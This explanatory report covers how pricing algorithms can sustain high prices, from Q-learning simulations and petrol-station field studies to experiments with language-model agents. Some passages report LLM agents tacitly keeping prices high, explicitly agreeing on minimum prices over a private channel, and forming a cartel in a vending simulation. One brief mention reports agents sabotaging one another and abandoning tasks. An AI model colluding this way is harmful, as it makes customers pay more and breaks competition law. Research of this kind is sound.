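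## Why do pricing algorithms settle on high prices without agreeing to?

Two pricing programs can keep prices high if each has learned that the other will respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Prices can also stay high because the programs model their market incorrectly, or because one seller reacts faster than its rival. Economists have produced all of these outcomes in models and simulations but disagree about how often to expect them in real markets.

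Prices are high, or supracompetitive, when they exceed the competitive price, which is the price sellers reach if each maximises its profit in a single round.

### When a high price can last

Suppose two sellers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both keep their prices high, each earns 10 a round. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 a round until the other responds. If both then charge the competitive price, each earns 4 a round.

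In the repeated game described earlier, δ was the chance of another round. Here it is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar of profit one round from now, which also reflects that sellers prefer money sooner. If each seller would answer a price cut by competing for ever, the same comparison as before shows that high prices hold if

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit) = (18 − 10) / (18 − 4) ≈ **0.57**.

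High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. If n sellers offer identical goods at the monopoly price, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit per round, while one that undercuts the rest gets all of it for a round. If the competition that follows leaves no profit, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for two sellers and 0.75 for four.

A round in this formula lasts as long as rivals need to respond, so faster responses raise δ. Some sellers might value a dollar of profit a year from now at 50 cents, perhaps because their product will soon be out of date. If rivals take a year to respond, δ is 0.5 and undercutting is profitable. If they respond within a month, δ is 0.5^(1/12), or about 0.94, and if they respond within a day, it is about 0.998. The sellers are no more patient than before, but a price cut now brings in extra profit for only a day. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*,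 lists this among the ways that pricing programs could make collusion possible in markets where it used to fail. Rivals can respond this quickly only if they can see the cut, which is usually easy online.

High prices can last when the condition holds, but sellers won't necessarily find them. Under the Folk Theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). Human sellers can agree on one by talking, though competition law forbids this. Programs that never communicate would have to find one by trial and error.

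### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it can charge. In pricing experiments the state is usually the prices that all sellers charged in the last round. The entry Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of all present and future profit, discounted by δ, if it charges price a in state s and chooses the best-looking price from then on. Each round has four steps:

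1. The program looks up the current state, s.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes it picks one at random to see what happens.
3. It observes its profit, π, and the new state, s′.
4. It corrects the one entry it has just tested:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest entry in row s′].

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Take α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the profits from the example above. Both sellers charged the high price last round, and the program's table gives 200 both for staying high and for undercutting, which is what 10 a round for ever is worth (10/0.05). The program tries undercutting and earns 18. Its rival responds, and the best entry in the new row is 80, the value of 4 a round for ever. The entry for undercutting becomes

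0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × (18 + 0.95 × 80) = 170 + 14.1 = 184.1.

The program now assigns a lower value to undercutting than to keeping its price high, even though undercutting earned more in that round. It needs no concept of retaliation, or even of a rival, to learn this. But it learns this only if the rival retaliates, and the rival also starts out untrained.

### The experiment that started the debate

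In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether two such programs would learn to retaliate against each other. They simulated a market with two similar products, in which the cheaper seller gains customers but not all of them. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered only the two prices from the last round. Each program's table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 states with 15 possible choices in each, or 3,375 entries. Both programs began by choosing at random and experimented less over time. In the version the economists studied most closely, the chance of a random price was still 67% after 100,000 rounds and fell to about 2% after a million.

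They measured the results with a profit gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the competitive profit is 4 and the monopoly profit is 10, a seller that earns 9 has an index of 5/6, or 0.83. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of experimentation, with 1,000 runs for each. The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 in the version they studied most closely. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

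The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average with settings in the middle of the range, or about eight years if a round lasts five minutes. A run counted as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

Programs that had merely learned badly might also charge high prices, so the economists tested whether these programs had learned to retaliate. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, and let the other follow its learned rule. In the next round, the other program cut its price too, and the first program kept its price low even though its rival's last price had been high, as if a price war had begun. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95%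 of the time and typically cost the program that made it about 3% of its discounted profit.

When the forced cut was small, both programs charged less than the cut price in the next round before raising their prices again. Punishment explains this better than a drift back to a resting point. The permanent retaliation assumed in the formula never appeared. Programs that experiment would soon have triggered it by accident and been stuck with low prices, so rules that let prices recover did better.

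Two further tests support this reading. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the index fell to 0.16. Most of that remaining 0.16 could be due to the gaps between the 15 available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also priced almost competitively.

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When a competitor entered and left the market at random, the index dropped below 0.60 and price cuts were often profitable. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices learn to collude when they have few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly end up in price cycles that are still above the competitive level.

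Changes in demand don't always prevent collusion either. If demand doubles for one round, the gain from undercutting in the example rises from 8 to 16, while the later loss stays at 6 a round. The threshold for the discount factor δ therefore rises from 0.57 to 16/22, or about 0.73. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) explains that sellers with discount factors in a middle range can thus sustain high prices in downturns but must lower them in booms. Q-learning programs that could see the changes in demand still learned to earn more than the competitive profit.

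### High prices from mistaken learning

Programs can also arrive at high prices because they run the same experiments at the same time. Suppose two identical programs always happen to try the high price together and the low price together. Each earns a profit of 10 at the high price and 4 at the low one. Neither ever undercuts the other, which would earn it 18, so both calculate that the high price is best.

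*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found in 2021 that pricing algorithms using UCB can settle on high prices without agreeing to. UCB tries whichever option has the highest optimistic profit estimate. It makes no random choices, so two copies that see similar results keep choosing the same prices. More random variation in the profits they observe would break this pattern.

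Something similar can happen to a program that ignores its rivals and studies only how its own sales respond to its own price. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such a seller oblivious. In one of their simulated markets, two sellers have no costs, and each one's average sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. If the two prices vary independently, a seller that ignores its rival correctly learns that raising its price by 1 loses 1 unit of sales, and both sellers end up at 1.56. But if the prices always move together, the rival's increase restores 0.4 of a unit, so the seller appears to lose only 0.6. It then estimates its demand as 2.5 − 0.6p, for which the most profitable price is 2.5/1.2 = 2.08, so both sellers charge what a cartel would without ever considering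 each other.

Wu and Zeevi proved that this outcome is fragile. If oblivious sellers experiment less and less over time, prices can settle at many different levels. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers experimented equally, but prices ended close to it when one experimented much more than the other. The seller that experiments more learns its own demand correctly and can respond better, which gives each seller a reason to experiment more than the other. If all sellers keep experimenting strongly enough, prices converge to the competitive level.

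Endless experiments cost money, however. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates reaches the competitive price without that cost and earns more than one that ignores them. Wu and Zeevi therefore conclude that ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to raise prices, and they describe the high prices that sometimes result as "failures to learn". But even their informed sellers maximise revenue only in the next round, so the result does not rule out the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues found, which depends on looking further ahead.

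### High prices from fixed rules and unequal speed

Sellers can also end up with high prices when they fully understand the market. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, studied sellers who choose an automated pricing rule and can revise it only occasionally. In the simplest version, sellers can charge a low competitive price or a high monopoly price, and they choose among four rules: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, match the rival's price, or choose the opposite price.

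Suppose A always charges the low price. B loses nothing by choosing a rule that matches A's price, since both prices stay low for now. When A next gets to revise its rule, it can switch to matching as well and start from the high price. B's program follows almost at once, and both prices stay high. So a market in which both sellers always charge the low price doesn't last. With common types of demand, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome in this version. With more prices to choose from, both sellers still earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium that Lamba and Zhuk consider.

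The result is strong, but it depends on strong assumptions: programs react almost instantly, sellers can work out a rival's rule by testing it, and sellers' choices depend only on the rules currently in force. When Lamba and Zhuk allowed choices to depend on the whole history, many more outcomes became possible, including conflict. Matching a rival's price is also a form of tit-for-tat, so one mistaken price cut could go back and forth between the programs for a long time.

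In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise above the competitive level just because one seller can change its price faster than another. In Wu and Zeevi's example market, suppose one seller sets its price once a week while the other can respond within minutes. If the slow seller charges p, the fast one earns the most by charging 1.25 + 0.2p. The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will lower its price too, so it expects a cut to bring in fewer customers than if its rival kept its price fixed. Its best price is 1.63, and the fast seller responds with 1.58. Both prices are above the competitive 1.56, and both sellers earn more, the fast one most of all. Neither has to punish the other to keep prices up, because the fast seller is already setting the price that earns it the most at each moment.

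The effect is small in this example because the two products are not close substitutes. Brown and MacKay estimated its size for allergy medicines, using prices they collected every hour from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. These gaps may partly reflect other differences between the retailers. In a model fitted to the data, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

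A fast seller can raise prices further if it also commits to a threat. In the same example market, each seller earns 2.60 a round if both charge 2.08. If the slow seller lowers its price, the fast one can immediately undercut it, leaving the slow seller with at most 2.45. The slow seller should therefore charge 2.08 even if it cares only about this round's profit, so its discount factor no longer matters. The fast seller could earn 2.78 by undercutting a rival that charges 2.08. The only thing preventing this is that its program follows a rule that it cannot change on the spot.

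Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, call this coercion. They found that the fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and that customers can be worse off than under a cartel. Coercion can work even on a slow program that knows nothing about rivals. Each time that program tries a lower price, the fast seller cuts its price too, so the lower price seems to attract few customers. Correlated experiments cause the same error by chance, but here the fast seller causes it on purpose.

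### The sceptics' case

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm's goals. Calvano and colleagues' experiment supports this. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1% of profit today, so an owner who discounted at that rate would care almost nothing about what a program learns after 850,000 rounds. Shorter rounds would bring δ closer to 1, which in theory makes collusion easier to sustain. But Calvano and colleagues also found that the profit gain eventually falls as δ approaches 1, a known weakness of Q-learning, so faster pricing may make collusion harder for this program to learn.

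The sceptics also object that the programs in these experiments are too alike, because they start at the same moment with the same settings and the same list of prices. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the first alternative rule they tried would work better for a seller, and they suspect that sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement to make their programs this similar.

Bichler and colleagues (2026) studied bandit algorithms, which learn from the profit each price brings in and need far less data than Q-learning. They proved that an important class of these algorithms converges to the competitive price, or one next to it, in standard models of price competition. In their simulations, only UCB and Q-learning kept prices high, and only when all sellers used the same method. Mixing algorithms quickly led to competitive prices, and UCB's effect was much weaker with more than three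 sellers.

Each point has a reply. Calvano and colleagues' programs began to earn extra profit long before they finished learning, and firms can train programs in simulations before using them. Training in simulation helps only partly, however. When the economists paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs relearned to charge high prices in less than a tenth of the original time, but this still took thousands of rounds. A language model whose general training already covers how markets work might need no such training.

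How much the objection about identical programs matters depends on which software sellers buy. Bichler and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 130 companies offered pricing software by 2021, so two rivals will often use different products. But they may also choose the same popular one. Wu and Zeevi describe work by Cao and Hu (2026) showing that sellers who share one AI model can end up with prices above the competitive level.

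The results for bandit algorithms are also a weaker rebuttal than they seem. These programs typically learn from their own profits and do not track rivals' past prices, so they cannot learn to punish a particular price cut. In theory, they should compete, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did when they had no memory.

On balance, the sceptics are right that these simulations do not show that ordinary pricing software will learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues presented their experiment as a proof of concept, and it is still convincing as one, because the programs learned to retaliate without instructions or communication. The sceptics' objections are mostly about learning, so they do little to weaken Brown and MacKay's theory, which requires only that firms change prices at different speeds and that a pricing rule responds to rivals' prices.

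### Which of these is collusion?

Economists disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. Others, including Bichler and colleagues, count any lasting price above the competitive level that learning programs reach without being designed to, because customers pay the same whatever the cause.

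The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to do because it depends on whether a seller would gain by cutting its price, which an investigator can test.

| Why prices stay high | Would a seller gain by cutting its price? | Likely effect of better learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned retaliation | No, because its rival would cut too | May make collusion easier |
| Correlated experiments, or ignoring rivals | Yes, but its program has not discovered this | Tends to lower prices |
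| Unequal speed | No, because the faster rival would respond | Leaves the problem in place |

Of these three causes of high prices, only learned retaliation should be called collusion. Mistaken learning doesn't qualify because a seller with better software could profit by undercutting the others. If prices are high because some sellers reprice faster than others, and no seller is threatening to retaliate, each is simply doing the best it can for itself.

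Fixed rules are harder to classify. Two matching rules reward a high price and punish a low one, so Lamba and Zhuk have good reason to call the result collusion. Coercion also involves punishment, but only one seller imposes it and the other gives in.

Dorner adds that cutting a price in response to a rival's cut is weak evidence of collusion, because ordinary competitors also do this. A cut so deep that the seller loses money in the short term is stronger evidence, because it makes sense only as a way to change the rival's behaviour.

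The distinction matters less to courts in the United States because they generally look for an agreement between sellers, which none of these mechanisms requires. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained in a 1988 ruling that Dorner quotes that a court cannot easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets its prices.

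## Do real sellers' algorithms and language-model agents keep prices high?

The first study of pricing algorithms across an entire real-world market looked at German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers, and rivals' programs can read them too. According to trade publications, machine-learning software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017.

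Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting pricing software increased a gas station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, but only if the station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

### How the German study worked

Stations do not announce that a program sets their prices, so the economists had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, describe how in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these measures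 came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of their changes came in the summer of 2017, just as the software reached the market.

Stations that expect business to improve may be more likely to buy the software, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The economists therefore used the number of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of head office support, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. In a 2021 draft that used slightly different tests, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 38% for markets with two stations. Prices there rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

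These comparisons rule out some innocent explanations. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Unequal speed is also an unlikely cause. In Brown and MacKay's theory, one fast seller is enough to raise prices, and MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a superior algorithm can do so without collusion. But in Germany, margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. A plausible reason is that undercutting is still profitable against a manager who takes hours to notice, but not against a program that responds at once.

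The stations' behaviour fits this account. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Faster responses to rivals were one of the four signs used to identify adoption, which explains part of this finding but not the difference between cuts and rises.

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the programs were learning. A Q-learning program like the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment could not have learned from scratch in that time, because it would have needed 850,000 rounds, or one every 37 seconds. But commercial programs start by training on past prices and sales, according to Clark and Ershov, so they may need far less experience. Managers may also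 have spent the year adjusting the settings.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses better data on Swedish petrol stations, including which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful used AI between 2021 and 2023. Those stations changed their prices much more often and had somewhat lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Simple rule-based programs were common, and three of the four major chains bought theirs from outside suppliers.

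The Swedish results are consistent with the German ones. There were so few AI stations that most of them probably faced rivals without AI, and margins at German stations in that situation did not rise either. The Swedish results are still evidence that AI pricing alone does not raise margins.

### Price wars and resets on online marketplaces

Automated pricing at first made goods cheaper on online marketplaces. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) found that sellers cut their prices by 17% when they began to use repricing software, which adjusts prices automatically in response to rivals. Market prices fell by almost 10%.

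The companies that sell this software then developed "resetting", in which a program regularly raises its price to prompt competitors to raise theirs. Suppose two programs have undercut each other from $20 down to $12. Overnight, one goes back to $20. The other is set to stay a cent below its rival, so it rises to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. As with the two booksellers, a rule that always slightly undercuts a rival's price also follows that price up.

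When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both its rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. If a market first lost 9.67% to a price war and then gained 11.4% from resetting, its price would end up at

0.9033 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006

times the original, almost exactly where it began. The two estimates may not apply to the same products, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that resetting mostly cancels the savings that automation brought. Musolff's model predicts something worse, namely that prices over a full cycle will average the monopoly price. It also predicts that cycles could become much more common if the software stays as it is. So far they are relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller that uses repricing software.

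### Why field data cannot settle the cause

The researchers in these studies could not inspect the programs. Calvano and colleagues could force a program to cut its price and watch its rival retaliate, but economists studying a real market usually have only the price changes that happen to occur. An immediate response to a cut may be a learned punishment, a matching rule a manager chose from a menu, or ordinary competition.

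*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) shows that an outsider who looks only at prices could easily mistake sellers who aren't colluding for a cartel. In its model, two sellers use standard statistics to estimate demand and care only about profit in the current round, so neither has any reason to punish the other. Prices move towards the competitive level in the long run, but along the way both sellers repeatedly reach collusive prices, stay there for a while, and then cut their prices again.

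The German data also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have coordinated their prices through shared data, which would not be tacit collusion between separate programs. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

In *Algorithms in the Wild*, part of a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Bramante tested commercial repricers by running a custom-built pricing program on an online marketplace. The repricers were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under certain conditions. Fixed rules are therefore more likely than advanced learning to explain many of the high prices on such sites.

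### People choose the algorithm

The software can influence which rules people choose. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, asked people to set up pricing programs on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Each participant chose a starting price, a rule for changing it after winning the last sale, and another for changing it after losing. Two programs then competed for 50 rounds, and the one with the lower price won each sale.

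Some participants also saw a warning about price wars. Others could ask a language model for advice or choose from ready-made rules. Most of these features raised prices, mainly because people started with higher prices and chose less aggressive rules. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and advice from a language model did not raise them further. Commercial dashboards already include such features. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, so it has an interest in adding them.

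People can also undo what an algorithm has learned. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave 200 participants the option of using a Q-learning program that had already learned to collude, while another 100 set prices on their own. The program charged the monopoly price of 4 and punished a price cut by charging 1 in the next round. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A seller who cut the price to 3 earned 180 that round but only 30 the next, for a total of 210 over the two rounds instead of 240.

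Undercutting the program therefore did not pay, but participants did it anyway. They also overrode its advice, and fewer chose to use it as the experiment went on. By the last game, prices were higher among participants without a program than among those who could use one. People may intervene less often in practice. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers of petrol-pricing software, a large majority of its users let it run without intervening.

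### Two language models in one market

Language models can set prices without being trained for a particular market, so the objection that Q-learning is too slow does not apply to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) placed two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. If each product costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93.

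Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation, or the fact that the other seller was also a program.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One told the agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged them to try risky or aggressive options and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets but much higher with the first, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked directly, agents with the first instructions also answered that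 undercutting sells more, so the wording seems to have changed their attention to this fact rather than their knowledge of it. A company could easily choose either set of instructions without thinking about collusion.

Fish and colleagues report that the results also held with GPT-5.2, when demand varied randomly, and when different kinds of pricing agents operated in the same market.

### Were the agents right to fear a price war?

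The agents' notes suggested that some agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such thoughts affected prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose its price again. In 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 3.9 cents. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, the price fell by 3.8 cents. Erasing the notes might have changed the price by itself, but they did this in both tests, so the difference of 7.7 cents must come mainly from what the sentences said.

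It is less clear that a price cut would have brought serious retaliation. With the first set of instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. If the first seller kept its price low, the other's cut would eventually reach about 2 cents. With the second set, it would reach only about 0.3 cents. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is very mild. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from $1.93 to $1.65 would earn about 16% more, even after its rival's average response.

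The rival might respond more harshly to a large price cut than to the small changes that make up most of these averages. If it would not, these high prices come from excessive caution, and a bolder seller could profit by undercutting. The high prices would then result from a learning mistake, like those in the previous section, rather than from learned retaliation.

Another experiment suggests that language models can find the competitive outcome but compete less hard against one another. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), sellers chose how much to produce, and total production determined the price. GPT-4 behaved competitively and did well against programs that always made the competitive choice or the best response to recent results. When language models faced each other, they produced less, and in some experiments prices reached at least twice the competitive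 level.

### When the sellers can talk

In a pricing game that Anthropic ran in 2026, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

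This was explicit collusion, because the agents discussed it. Fish and colleagues note that models also communicated to collude in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machines. The agents were told to maximise profit, and they formed a cartel without having to be taught that it would be profitable.

Anthropic's agents still matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct way to communicate, by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but does not say how high the prices were. The match alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price when competition is fierce. The agreement on minimum prices is much stronger evidence.

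### Which differences weaken coordination

Real companies have different goals, data and software, so their agents may coordinate less well than two copies of one model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximise short-term profit. The agents could not talk to each other.

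| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
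| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Theory predicts the first two drops, since the threat of a price war deters a seller from cutting its price only if the seller cares about later profits and its rival would notice the cut. Each difference reduced the price increase by more than half.

A difference in size between two models had almost no effect, except that prices took longer to settle. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The increase with three sellers is more surprising, because collusion should get harder as sellers are added. Part of it may come from measuring against the competitive price, which usually falls when there are more sellers. Coordination broke down with five sellers.

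Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that models from different companies can still keep prices high together. Lee used a market like the one in Fish and colleagues' study, with four sellers run by agents based on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers used either four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

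With four copies of the same model, the results depended heavily on the model. Claude agents reached a profit gain index of 0.79 and Gemini agents 0.72, but DeepSeek agents reached only 0.24. GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away so many customers that profits suffered. Customers in such a market pay more than they would to a monopolist, even though the profit gain index shows no collusion.

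Mixing models did not lower the index on average. The index tended to rise when Gemini was included, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high. It tended to fall when Claude was included, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the markets with all four models had a significantly lower index than the average market with a single model. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop prices from settling. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) likewise found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model when they competed by choosing quantities.

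The two sets of results are consistent if sellers' goals and information affect coordination more than which company made their model. Keppo and colleagues weakened coordination by giving sellers different time horizons or different data, whereas Lee's agents all had the same instructions and saw the same kind of price history. The Q-learning results show that a completely different kind of program can also disrupt coordination, but two language models from different companies may be too alike to do so.

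Having more sellers does not reliably prevent high prices either. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, four DeepSeek-R1 agents raised prices by only 11%, but in Lee's experiment, four Claude agents captured most of the extra profit a monopolist would earn.

### Who collects the extra profit

Gemini did the most to raise prices in Lee's mixed markets, but DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its price high while others charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new price cuts.

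A seller in this market can gain a lot by undercutting the others. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the others don't, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each. Economists have long described the same problem in markets with a price leader, where the leader limits its own sales to keep the price up while its followers sell more.

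This makes the arrangement less secure than it looks from the average profits. A company whose agent keeps the price high for everyone else has a reason to replace it with a more aggressive one. But if the company compares its profit only with what it would earn under full competition, it may see no problem.

### How likely is this among real sellers?

Language-model pricing is still too new for a study like the one of German petrol stations, but some large companies have started to use it. Fish and colleagues mention the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Hillenbrand and colleagues report that simple rules remain much more common in online retail, so matching and resetting probably influence prices more today than any strategy a language model has developed.

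An economy-wide rise in prices looks unlikely on this evidence. Sellers in most markets differ in ways that weakened coordination in the experiments, such as one needing cash this month or having better data than its rivals. Repricing software lowered average prices when sellers first adopted it. Prices could plausibly rise by several percent where two to four sellers can see one another's prices and all leave pricing to software. Local petrol markets fit that description, and some in Germany have probably had such an increase already.

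Better models could make high prices more common. Lee used the cheapest models, with as little reasoning as their makers allowed. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models set up the pricing rules, models that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat and reached substantially higher prices than people did. Models without that ability more often chose to undercut, which kept their prices low.

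Software suppliers could also remove some of the differences between sellers' agents that now protect customers. If a supplier gives every client the same default goal of long-run profit and the same feed of competitors' prices, their agents will be equally patient and well informed, even if each client picks a different model. In most of these experiments, the sellers could not communicate with each other, but many agents in real companies can send email.

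## Are accidental conflict and unintended price coordination the same process?

Accidental conflict and unintended price coordination are opposite results of the same situation. Two rivals deal with each other repeatedly, each sees at least some of what the other does, and each holds back because the other would retaliate. Between armed states this restraint is called deterrence, and most people want it to last, while between sellers it is called collusion, and their customers want it to collapse. An accidental war is a breakdown of this restraint, so its market equivalent is an accidental price war rather than a high price.

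In both cases, agents hold back only if the losses from future retaliation outweigh the one-time gain from defecting. This condition doesn't depend on how their restraint affects anyone else. Restraint between two security agents benefits the users of both networks, while restraint between two sellers makes customers pay more. In some cases the effects are mixed. In Anthropic's programming experiment, some truces ended the sabotage only because two of the three agents abandoned their tasks.

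### A price war that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how such an arrangement can break down by accident. In their model, firms choose how much to produce but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which drops if someone overproduces but also if demand happens to be weak. The firms follow a simple rule:

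1. Each firm limits its output, which keeps the price high.
2. If the price falls below a set level, the trigger price, all firms compete normally for a fixed number of weeks.
3. They then limit their output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

Suppose several salt producers each earn 10 a week when they all limit production and 4 a week during a price war, which lasts ten weeks and starts when the price falls below $7 a sack. When they all limit production, the price averages $10, but weak demand pushes it below $7 in 2.5% of weeks. A producer that secretly makes more salt earns 13 that week, but the extra salt lowers the average price to $8.50 and raises the chance of a price below $7 to 12.5%.

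With no cheating, an average of 40 weeks pass before a price war begins. The producers therefore earn 10 for 80% of the time and 4 for the other 20%, or 8.8 on average, and each price war costs them 10 × (8.8 − 4) = 48. Cheating for a week brings in an extra 3 but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a price war, for an expected loss of

0.10 × 48 = **4.8**.

So nobody cheats, but a price war still breaks out about once a year. Shorter wars would not solve this, because if they lasted five weeks, the expected loss from cheating would be only about 2.7, and cheating would be profitable.

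In the model, each firm knows that a low price means weak demand, because it can work out that the others have no reason to cheat. The firms start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they let one low price pass. This differs from the spiral model of war, in which each side misjudges the other's motives. Better understanding could stop a spiral, but it would not stop these price wars, because the firms already understand each other's motives.

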